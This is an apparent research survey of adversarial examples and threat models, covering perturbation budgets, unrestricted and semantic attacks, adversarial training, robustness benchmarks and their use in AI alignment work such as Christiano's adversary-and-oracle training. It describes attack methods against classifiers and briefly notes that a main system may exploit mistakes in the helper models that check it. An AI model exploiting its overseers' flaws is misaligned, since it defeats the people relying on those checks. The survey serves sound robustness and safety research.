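# Unrestricted and Semantic Adversarial Examples as Threat Models for AI Alignment

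## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and threat models

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning system fail. Researchers have studied such inputs intensively since 2013, mostly on image-recognition programs, and most of this work lets the attacker make only a tiny change to an existing image. The perturbation budget limits the size of that change. An unrestricted adversarial example need not stay within any budget. A semantic adversarial example results from changing a feature that a person can name, such as color, pose or lighting, without changing the correct answer. Choosing between these means choosing a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

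Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as their builders intend. Good behavior on average is not enough, because some outputs would be unacceptable even once. In addition, an attacker, or an optimization process working against a reward model (a learned stand-in for human scores), will seek out the inputs on which a system fails. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) presented adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term, and attributed part of the difficulty to the need for good outputs on every possible input.

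### Classifiers and the data they learn from

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a gray-scale picture of 10 by 10 pixels, the input x is a list of 100 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the label y might be "cat" or "ostrich". In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe a learned model as a parametric function, meaning a formula with many adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. A training procedure sets the classifier's parameters using examples of inputs paired with the right outputs.

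The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the error of a model with parameters θ on an input x with correct label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training aims to find parameters that make the expected loss E[L(θ, x, y)] small over pairs (x, y) drawn from some data distribution. Developers don't have access to this distribution, so they minimize the average loss over a training set and then check the model on a held-out test set.

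That check measures only how the model performs on further inputs from the same distribution. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explains how an attacker breaks the usual assumption that examples are "independent and identically distributed". The attacker can send unusual inputs, so the distribution differs from the one the model learned from. The attacker can also find a single input that causes a mistake and send it every time, so the examples are no longer independent. A model with 99.9% accuracy on its test set may then be wrong on every input the attacker sends. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, add that a low average error does not rule out accidents either, and that systems often report high confidence on blatant errors, so trusting a model only when it is certain does not solve the problem.

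### Small changes, and the attacker's intent

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and used L-BFGS, an optimization algorithm, to look for the smallest pixel change that would make the network output that label. They made AlexNet, an image network from 2012, label one picture after another "ostrich" this way. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the altered pictures looked just like the originals.

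*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a follow-up by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, reports that in the 2013 experiments the same altered picture often fooled other networks, including those with a different architecture or training set. Much simpler models were also vulnerable, so the weakness was not specific to deep networks. Battista Biggio's group found similar gradient-based attacks at about the same time and published first.

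The small size of the change made the result striking and easy to verify. If two pictures look the same and a network gives them different labels, at least one of the labels is wrong. But an attacker does not need to keep the change small. Goodfellow now prefers a definition, worked out with his co-authors on the OpenAI post, that covers any input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a ...", whether or not it resembles another input.

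Goodfellow counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example, because he went looking for a strange setting that would fool the model (a state-of-the-art system tagged the picture only as "material"). He judges a model against correct behavior. Human perception is the best available approximation of this in tasks like object recognition, but people make mistakes and fall for illusions. He also allows that an adversarial example may fail to fool the model. Otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and there would be no point in measuring it.

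### The standard problem

Most research has nevertheless kept to a narrower game. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed papers on defenses and found that nearly all of them set the attacker the same task. Given an example x with label y, find the change δ that solves

maximize L(x+δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here the parameters θ are fixed, ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖ is an l_p norm, which measures the size of the change. For finite p ≥ 1 it is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), summed over the pixels. The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l_infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) looked at 32 papers and found 27, each with more than 100 citations, that measured attacks by pixel norms.

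Researchers then report the model's accuracy after the attack, averaged over a test set. This average guarantees nothing about the worst input. It also overstates robustness when the attack fails to find a δ that would fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defenses that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

The formula assumes that x comes from the data distribution and that the attacker does not choose it. It also assumes that adding δ preserves the label, because the score compares the model's output on x+δ with y, the label somebody gave to x.

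Goodfellow defends this setup only as a research tool. Ideally, researchers would test a classifier on arbitrary inputs, but people would then have to label every attack image, which is slow and expensive. Reusing the labels of nearby images avoids that work. On this view, ε should be as large as label preservation allows, to cover as much of the input space as possible, and the idea that the change is meant to be invisible is a common misconception. He calls the result a "toy game" and warns that real attacks will not stay inside the norm ball, the set of inputs the budget permits.

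The choice of norm matters even for the toy game. In Goodfellow's comparison on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the closest pair of different digits by l_2 distance is a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 readable but has an l_2 size of 4.8, so an l_2 budget large enough to allow this harmless noise also allows turning a 4 into a 9. In l_infinity, the noise has a size of only 0.3, which is smaller than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits.

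But l_infinity has failures too. Shifting a 10 by 10 pixel picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping around to the left edge, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 100 pixels change by 1, so the change measures 1 in l_infinity and √100 = 10 in l_2. Brightening every pixel of a uniform gray picture of the same size by 8/255, a typical l_infinity budget, measures about 0.03 in l_infinity and 0.31 in l_2. A person would describe either picture in the same words before and after the change, but the shift is about 32 times as large as the brightening in both norms and far exceeds the budget.

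Any budget large enough to allow the shifted stripes also allows an attacker to erase the stripes. Replacing the striped picture with a uniform mid-gray changes each pixel by 0.5, which is a distance of 0.5 in l_infinity and 5 in l_2, half the distance to the shifted stripes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly gray and so fool any classifier.

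Stripes are an extreme case, since neighboring pixels in an ordinary photograph are more alike and a shift produces a smaller l_p distance. Still, Gilmer and colleagues argue that a one-pixel shift would be a large perturbation for most images in any l_p metric, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that closeness in an l_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

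### What the attacker knows

A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. In the black-box setting, the model's internals are hidden, but the attacker can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" inconsistently. Whether the attacker sees probabilities or only the top label matters, as does any limit on the number of queries.

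Hiding a model's internals gives limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model to imitate the target's answers, use the substitute's gradients to compute adversarial examples, and send those to the target. Many of them will work because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others, as Szegedy and colleagues had already found. Some defenses deny the attacker a useful gradient without correcting the model's mistakes, which is called gradient masking.

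Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the lock opens only if the system mistakes them for an authorized user.

Threat models also differ in whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. In the white-box setting, the defender publishes a model first and the attacker adapts to it. Goodfellow gives this order as the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

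### Adversarial training

The best-known defense is to train a model on inputs found by searching for its failures. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as one optimization problem inside another:

minimize over θ the expected value of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x+δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the standard attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the worst version of each example that the attack finds.

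For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to its edge, and repeats. The training procedure then updates the parameters on the resulting image, with the original label. An earlier attack needs less computation because it takes only one large step. With large budgets, networks trained against that attack learned to handle the few patterns characteristic of it but had no resistance to PGD.

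PGD has no theoretical guarantee of finding the worst change, but experiments support its use. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and repeatedly reached nearly the same loss. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, they trained with an l_infinity budget of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a white-box PGD attack of 20 steps it got 45.8% right. When the attack pictures came from a separately trained copy of the network the figure was 64.2%, and when they came from a copy with ordinary training it was 86.0%. The attacker's access to the model thus accounts for a gap of up to 40 points, and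 a robustness figure without a stated threat model means very little. (The numbers date from 2017 and are of historical interest.)

Any assurance this training gives covers only the changes in the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues chose the l_infinity ball as their set and left better notions of similarity to later research. Their MNIST network also kept good accuracy against l_2 attacks, which suggested that some robustness carried over. A year later, Goodfellow reported that other researchers had broken the same network by switching to an l_1 budget, which limits the sum of all pixel changes. He saw no defense that generalized beyond its own norm ball.

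### "Unrestricted" and "semantic"

Without a perturbation budget, definitions of adversarial examples vary. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) assume an oracle o that returns an image's true label, in practice a human judgment. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x that looks realistic to people and for which the classifier's label f(x) differs from o(x). Traditional adversarial examples are a subset, because they must also lie within ε of a correctly classified test image with the same true label. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) keeps the condition that f(x) differs from o(x) but drops the realism requirement, so any image with a recognizable class qualifies. Neither definition requires intent, so both include ordinary test-set errors, which Goodfellow's definition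 excludes.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, start from an existing image x and look for an image x* in which people still see the same object but the classifier does not, with no limit on the size of the change. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, apply both "unrestricted" and "semantic" to changes in color and texture. Using both terms is somewhat justified, since a strong color change exceeds any normal perturbation budget without changing what the object is.

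A semantic attack starts from an existing picture, while an unrestricted attack doesn't have to. If a classifier failed on the shifted stripes, the failure would be semantic, and the old label would still apply because shifting a striped picture leaves it striped. An unrestricted attack may also use a picture that the attacker generated from scratch or found on the internet, and Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by this freedom in choosing inputs. Such a picture has no original to take a label from, so somebody has to look at it and decide what it shows. Song and colleagues paid five people to label each image and took the majority vote, with a button for images that belonged to no class.

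## The security argument against small perturbation budgets

In the standard problem, the attacker gets an image drawn at random from the data and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who works under these rules and could not find one. Their criticism covers only defense papers that claim a security benefit, not work on small perturbations that has other aims, such as better generalization.

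In their view, a threat model for security should take the attacker's goals from real systems. It should also give neither attacker nor defender a practical strategy that always wins, since there is little to learn from a game that one side can always win.

### Five sets of rules for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by their action space, the set of inputs they can submit. This set depends on whether the attacker chooses the starting point and on what the finished input must still look like or do.

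| Action space | Starting point | Limit on the finished input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | People cannot detect any change | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The content stays the same | Illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | A person would take it for a real input | Television advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
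| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain content or payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, the attacker has to get the stream past an automated system that compares it with the copyrighted one. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a re-filmed television screen as long as they can follow the match. Pirates already alter streams in these ways. The same rules apply to someone who posts compromising pictures of a particular person and has to evade a filter. The pictures may look altered, but they must clearly show that person.

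The voice assistant is a weaker example, as Gilmer and colleagues admit. It requires a listener in the room who might become suspicious, and a device that doesn't confirm the command aloud. Without the listener, the attacker can play any noise, and the case becomes unconstrained. Their other example of a non-suspicious input is stronger. A group of people banned from a building wants to get any one of its members past face-recognition cameras, while guards watch for covered faces. The group can send whichever member it likes, in any disguise that passes for a real face.

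Spammers have even more freedom, because they can send any message that delivers the advertisement. Some put the text into an image composed from scratch to evade the filter, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

The remaining category is the indistinguishable perturbation, where the attacker's change must be undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers face this constraint, and found no compelling case. Many attackers would benefit from subtlety, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can make a visible one or start from a different input. Even so, this category is the closest to the standard rules, which Gilmer and colleagues inferred from the evaluations in well over fifty defense papers.

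### Stop signs and malware

The real threat that defense papers mention most often is a stop sign that an attacker has altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues ask what someone who wanted to cause crashes at an intersection would do. This attacker doesn't have to keep the alteration small, and could use stickers, scratches or other defacement. The altered signs that Ivan Evtimov and others demonstrated in 2017 were far from subtle.

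Knocking the sign over is easier still. It takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle, because the classifier has no sign left to recognize. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may not transfer to the system in the car.

The comparison with a fallen sign isn't entirely fair, since a fallen sign also misleads human drivers and somebody will soon put it back up. An attacker who wants only the automated cars to fail has a reason to leave the sign readable to people. But the attacker can still change the sign much more than a norm budget would allow while keeping it readable.

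However robust its classifier is, a self-driving car must cope with signs that blow over in the wind, intersections that lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but classifies ordinary stop signs less accurately. Evtimov himself later moved toward this position. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, by Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, draws on their security evaluation of a widely deployed product and argues for studying whole systems, whereas most research had studied neural networks on their own.

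Malware is a better example of a real threat, because the attackers exist and make money. But at least two defense papers assumed that these attackers take a random malicious program and change only a few of the features the detector computes from it (a small change in l_0, the number of altered entries). Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, and some already encrypt the payload and randomize the routine that decrypts it. They care about the detector's features only when that helps them evade it. In slides for a talk on attacks that matter, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defenses, likewise noted that l_p perturbations are irrelevant to attacks on real malware detectors (Carlini, 2021).

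An imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard to change or sorts suspicious files for human analysts. Whether it is good enough depends on the effort and money an attacker needs to evade it, which an l_p norm does not measure.

The remaining examples have a similar weakness. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose the license plate in photographs, which would make it unreadable to a human reviewer as well as the software. If an adversarial plate fools only the software, the picture may go to a human reviewer who can read it.

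### What the robustness score measures

The norm can be a very poor approximation of what people notice, as the shifted stripes showed. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures that are all the same l_2 distance from a reference picture, but some look far more different from it than others. What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, so no single ε marks the limit of perception.

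The usual score is also only an average. It estimates

E over (x, y) of 1[f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y],

where δ_adv is the worst change the attack found within the budget, and the bracket counts as 1 if the model f gets the changed picture wrong and as 0 otherwise. With a perfect attack, this is the probability that a randomly drawn picture lies within ε of a mistake. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this number.

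Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 74%. An attacker who must work with one random picture fails about three times out of four. If the attacker may try ten random pictures, the chance of succeeding on at least one is 1 − 0.74^10, or about 95%. A worst-case guarantee would require the model to be robust on every input that could occur, not just on a test sample.

Even the average is NP-hard to compute exactly (no efficient method is known). Some papers reported higher robustness against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. Those results cannot be right, because the stronger attacker can always do what the weaker one does. They show that the search for δ_adv failed.

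Gilmer and colleagues add a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and waits for a mistake. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to this, and many had increased the error on unaltered pictures. For instance, the attack would succeed more than twice as often against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network as against the same architecture with ordinary training. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, attacked it this way and posted pictures of everyday objects that had fooled it, including a granola bar and a traffic cone.

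Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and wrote a subsection of his own. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. Designers should estimate the share p of inputs that will come from an attacker, because a model's overall accuracy is (1 − p) times its ordinary accuracy plus p times its robust accuracy. In the example he cited, one defense beat the undefended model only if attackers sent at least 7.1% of the inputs. This calculation still assumes that attackers stay within the perturbation budget.

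Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the perturbation budget. Their target was Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, then the best defense under the standard rules, which nobody had broken within its l_infinity budget. One attack could change the background freely but had to leave the digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, with no access to the model's internals, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of 6 tries to cause an error. A norm ball large enough to include the background changes would also contain other digits, so better results within the standard rules are unlikely to stop such attacks.

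### The case for keeping the budget

The main reply came a few months later from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses whose authors include Goodfellow and Mądry. They concede that the l_p threat model is "highly limited" and that passing its test does not imply robustness against realistic attackers. But they argue that a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

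A model that fails against small perturbations also fails against a less restricted attacker, provided that attacker can find and make the same perturbations. Some real attackers can't. A small change to a malware detector's input features may not correspond to any working program, and a website that bans users after one rejected upload denies them the many queries that a black-box search needs. The inference seems to hold for image classifiers that accept digital files from anyone, since an attacker can set every pixel.

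Carlini and colleagues also value the budget because it makes claims of robustness testable. Without a stated threat model, there is no standard for which attacks would refute such a claim. With one, researchers can estimate a definite quantity and use it to compare defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold that an attack outside the stated budget can be instructive but does not break a defense that was never claimed to withstand it.

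Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equally definite measure to offer. There is no formula for deciding whether a change preserves the content of a picture, and some of the best automatic measures of similarity are deep networks with the same weaknesses that are being tested. As a stopgap, they propose collecting families of content-preserving changes, keeping some of them out of training, and testing the model on those. This gives up the search for the worst case in exchange for a number that researchers can measure reliably.

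Small perturbations are also useful outside security. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate search might find it. A strong search that finds nothing is good evidence against accidental failures of the kind it covers. Carlini and colleagues also treat robustness as a measure of how far machine perception remains from human perception, since tiny changes can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing.

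Gilmer and colleagues do not object to such motives, but they urge researchers to state them openly. Catherine Olsson expanded on this point in a 2019 post for AI alignment researchers, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*. She distinguished problems worth studying because researchers do not understand something, even if no criminal will ever exploit it, from threat models, which have to describe what an attacker would plausibly do. Olsson thought that machine-learning experts usually knew the difference, while journalists and policy people often missed it.

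The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, was less sure about the experts. Many papers study imperceptible changes without giving either kind of reason, and he wondered whether some researchers present a research problem as a practical threat to get their papers accepted. He compared legitimate research of this kind to theoretical work in AI safety, which makes assumptions known to be false in order to clarify a problem first.

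In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gives the example of a model that labels a slightly altered picture of a cat as guacamole. He says nobody will ever mount that attack, but that it reveals something fundamental about how easy it is to make models fail. Olsson's distinction between threat models and research problems resolves much of the dispute, because most of the objections concern the former and the best replies concern the latter. But a simplified problem is still worth working on only if researchers solve it or learn something that applies beyond it.

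### Robustness within the budget in 2026

The most widely used record of progress is RobustBench, an online leaderboard. Its maintainers test each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, and lower the score if someone finds a better attack. According to its front page, RobustBench started with l_infinity and l_2 budgets because researchers had studied these settings most. The maintainers chose them to make results comparable, not to model a particular attacker.

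On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network on the list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.0% under attack with an l_infinity budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% under attack. The network ranked first in April 2026 scores 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. It dates from 2024, and its training included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists it first.

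*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended models on RobustBench, the newest of which was from 2024, with the best ordinary classifiers. The table gives its figures for the model with the highest AutoAttack score in each category. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Data set and budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered pictures |
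|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_2 of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity of 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet, l_infinity of 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity of 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |

The scores under attack are probably too high. All four come from MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. An attack adapted to that operation lowered the CIFAR-10 l_infinity score from 75.28% to 73.10%, which is why RobustBench ranks this model second.

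These results support the claim that small perturbation budgets provide a useful test that any secure model must pass. More than twelve years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper, the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of pictures when no pixel changes by more than about 3% of its range. That is enough to conclude that the model is unsafe against a capable adversary who controls the pixels, without testing a more realistic attack.

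The test set attack is a weaker objection to defended models than it used to be. The leading defended model errs on 6.3% of unaltered pictures, and the ordinary network on the same list errs on 5.2%. By Goodfellow's formula, the defended model is the better choice once about 1.5% of inputs come from attackers. For Mądry and colleagues' network, that threshold was about 15%. The comparison is biased toward the defended model, because the ordinary network is smaller and was not trained on synthetic pictures. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's data errs on only 0.5%. If it also misclassifies every attacked input, the threshold rises to about 7%. Bunzel complains that papers on defenses rarely report how much accuracy is lost on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, the loss exceeds 20 percentage points even for the most robust model.

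The leading model also exposed a fault in the measurement. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, its developers, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), estimated how robustness grows with computing power, model size and data, and found that it levels off below 100%. They then showed people the altered pictures that their model had got wrong, and the people got many of them wrong too. In those cases the attack had stayed within the budget but destroyed the content, so the original label no longer applied. Some of the missing 26 points are therefore not mistakes by the model, and the leaderboard does not show which. Bartoldson and colleagues call for attacks that take into account whether the picture is still valid, which brings back the judgment about content that the budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

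## Alignment and failures defined by unacceptable outputs

Under the standard rules, the score depends on the picture's correct label, so someone has to judge whether the attack changed the picture's content. Alignment researchers mostly count an output as a failure if a person or model judges it unacceptable, given the input. That judgment doesn't require an original picture for comparison, so they could drop the limit on the input.

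The main motivation for *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was the harm a single failure can do. The paper distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where developers have to prevent the worst case. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler traces this way of dividing the alignment problem to the researcher Paul Christiano.

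A clean test record is weak evidence against rare failures. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) contains a simple calculation. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in n independent cases and will face m more of the same kind after release. Let p be its chance of behaving acceptably in any one case, with every value of p equally likely beforehand. After n clean cases, p has the density (n+1)pⁿ. The probability that all m new cases go well is the integral of (n+1)pⁿ⁺ᵐ from 0 to 1, or (n+1)/(n+m+1), so the probability of at least one unacceptable output is

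m / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean cases, this comes to about 1% for the next 10,000 cases and about 50% for the next million. Hubinger considers the uniform prior conservative. But the formula also assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and an attacker who picks the inputs breaks that assumption.

A system can also fail without an attacker. A system in use meets situations nobody foresaw, and another system's optimization can push it into errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, considers helper models that train or check a more capable main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper's mistakes if it is trained on the helper's score.

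A perturbation budget may not cover such inputs, and it also misses failures on inputs that nobody has altered. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the toy example of an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with a blue door, the agent may go to the door or to a red object that isn't a door. If it goes to the red object, it navigates as competently as before but toward the wrong goal.

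*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says it is unclear how to define adversarial perturbations rigorously in general. It suggests training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, including the smallest perturbation that leads to an unacceptable outcome. A user would then review these cases and add them to the training data, though this might require too much data to be practical. This approach still measures the size of the perturbation, but it defines failure by an unacceptable outcome instead of a label.

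### Three definitions of failure

Let f(x) be a system's output on the input x. A system fails if an input of the following kind exists:

| Type of failure | In symbols | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrong label within a budget | some x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ y(x₀) | Label the starting input x₀ once |
| (b) Wrong label on a clear input | some x in U with f(x) ≠ h(x) | Label every x the attacker submits, and check that people agree |
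| (c) Unacceptable output | some x in P with B(x, f(x)) = 1 | Decide whether x is plausible and whether f(x) is unacceptable |

Here y(x₀) is the label of the starting input, U is the set of inputs that people label unambiguously, and h(x) is the label they give x. P is the set of plausible inputs, and B equals 1 when the judge finds the output unacceptable for that input.

In the stop sign example, definition (a) covers only slight alterations. Definition (b) covers any defacement that leaves the sign readable, but it does not apply once somebody has knocked the sign over, because there is no sign left to label. Under definition (c), the judge looks at the whole car and asks whether it drove into a busy intersection at full speed. A car that misreads the sign but stops because it detects cross traffic has not failed under (c).

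The judge can often recognize an unacceptable output without knowing the best one. For example, a judge can rule out driving past a school at 65 miles per hour without deciding whether 15 or 20 is better. This matters most for systems that write text or take actions, where many different outputs would be fine. Definition (b) is the special case of (c) in which every wrong label on a clear input counts as unacceptable. Alignment researchers usually set a more lenient standard. Hubinger, for example, counts honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting as acceptable.

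A system that always does nothing would meet this lenient standard, so developers must measure usefulness separately. The judge's verdicts are also harder to reuse. A human label for a picture remains valid for every classifier, but a verdict on an input and output doesn't cover the different output that a retrained model may give. Most importantly, somebody has to define what is unacceptable. People can agree that a picture shows a bird and still disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and this problem is most pressing for language models.

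### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano turned the third definition into a learning problem, which he called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

An agent goes through a series of episodes. Each produces a reward r between 0 and 1 and a transcript τ, the sequence of the agent's observations and actions. In the simplest case, the transcript consists of one input and the label the agent gave it. During training, the developers can consult an oracle, which decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle might be a quality analyst who reads the transcript. Since the oracle can also judge invented transcripts, training can begin before the agent has acted in the world.

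Christiano wants the oracle to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if two conditions hold:

- The agent made a catastrophically bad decision.
- The observations are plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

If the car speeds up in front of a pedestrian on a clear street, both conditions hold. If someone feeds its cameras images that no street could produce, the input fails the second condition, plausibility, however badly the car drives. Plausibility limits the inputs, as a perturbation budget would, but it depends on a person's judgment and needs no starting image.

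The agent cannot consult the oracle once it is deployed, because nobody has time to review each action. A single catastrophic transcript then counts as failure of the whole procedure. Christiano scores a learning procedure by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. He compares the agent with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, which earns somewhat less reward than the best policy overall.

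With unlimited access to the oracle, the problem has a simple solution. Before each episode, a hardening procedure does the following:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show each transcript to the oracle.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

The procedure ends if the agent is a competent learner. Each catastrophic transcript becomes a training example, and the number of these examples is at most the time the agent needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. But the search in step 1 is exponential. If the environment shows the agent one of just two observations at each of 100 timesteps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰.

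Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a game. A second learner, the adversary, picks the agent's observations in place of the environment, and the two alternate moves until they have a complete transcript. If the oracle labels the transcript catastrophic, the adversary wins and receives +1, and the agent receives −1. Otherwise the adversary receives −1. The agent begins a real episode only after the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row, and each adversary win restarts the count.

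This is adversarial training with the same nested structure as Mądry and colleagues' method. The adversary replaces the search within the norm ball, and the oracle replaces the label. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses the term "unrestricted adversarial training" for training on inputs not limited by a perturbation budget, including inputs that a generative model makes from scratch. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a classifier meant to catch every passage of text in which a person gets injured.

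The game gives no guarantee, because the adversary may miss a catastrophe that later occurs in the real world. Christiano considers a case in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 25th would then take about a year and the 35th more than a thousand years. Such failures could still occur in the real world, because it is far more complex than any training procedure. He thought the game had serious problems and would not work on its own, but developers could combine it with other techniques.

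### What the oracle should judge

Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. One commenter on his proposal called this a strong assumption and described a case in which it fails. Suppose the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle evaluates only outcomes. Then for any outcome the oracle would classify as catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of the agent's actions. For instance, a truck may push the agent's stationary car into a pedestrian. In this case, no policy is safe, and the hardening procedure never ends.

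One repair is to limit what the environment can do. The other is to judge the action by whether the agent could have known that it would lead to disaster. Christiano's two conditions suggest the second repair. They require a bad decision, which a parked car does not make when a truck hits it, and the oracle sees the actions as well as the observations.

But judging decisions changes the goal. As the commenter pointed out, the result is an agent that reliably behaves well, which doesn't guarantee that no catastrophe will ever happen. Another participant saw this as an advantage, because an agent charged with preventing every catastrophe would spend much of its effort on foreseeing and preventing disasters instead of doing its job. The first commenter did not expect the proposal to explain how the oracle should decide which disasters the agent could have foreseen, but thought it should have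 stated that the oracle must be able to do so.

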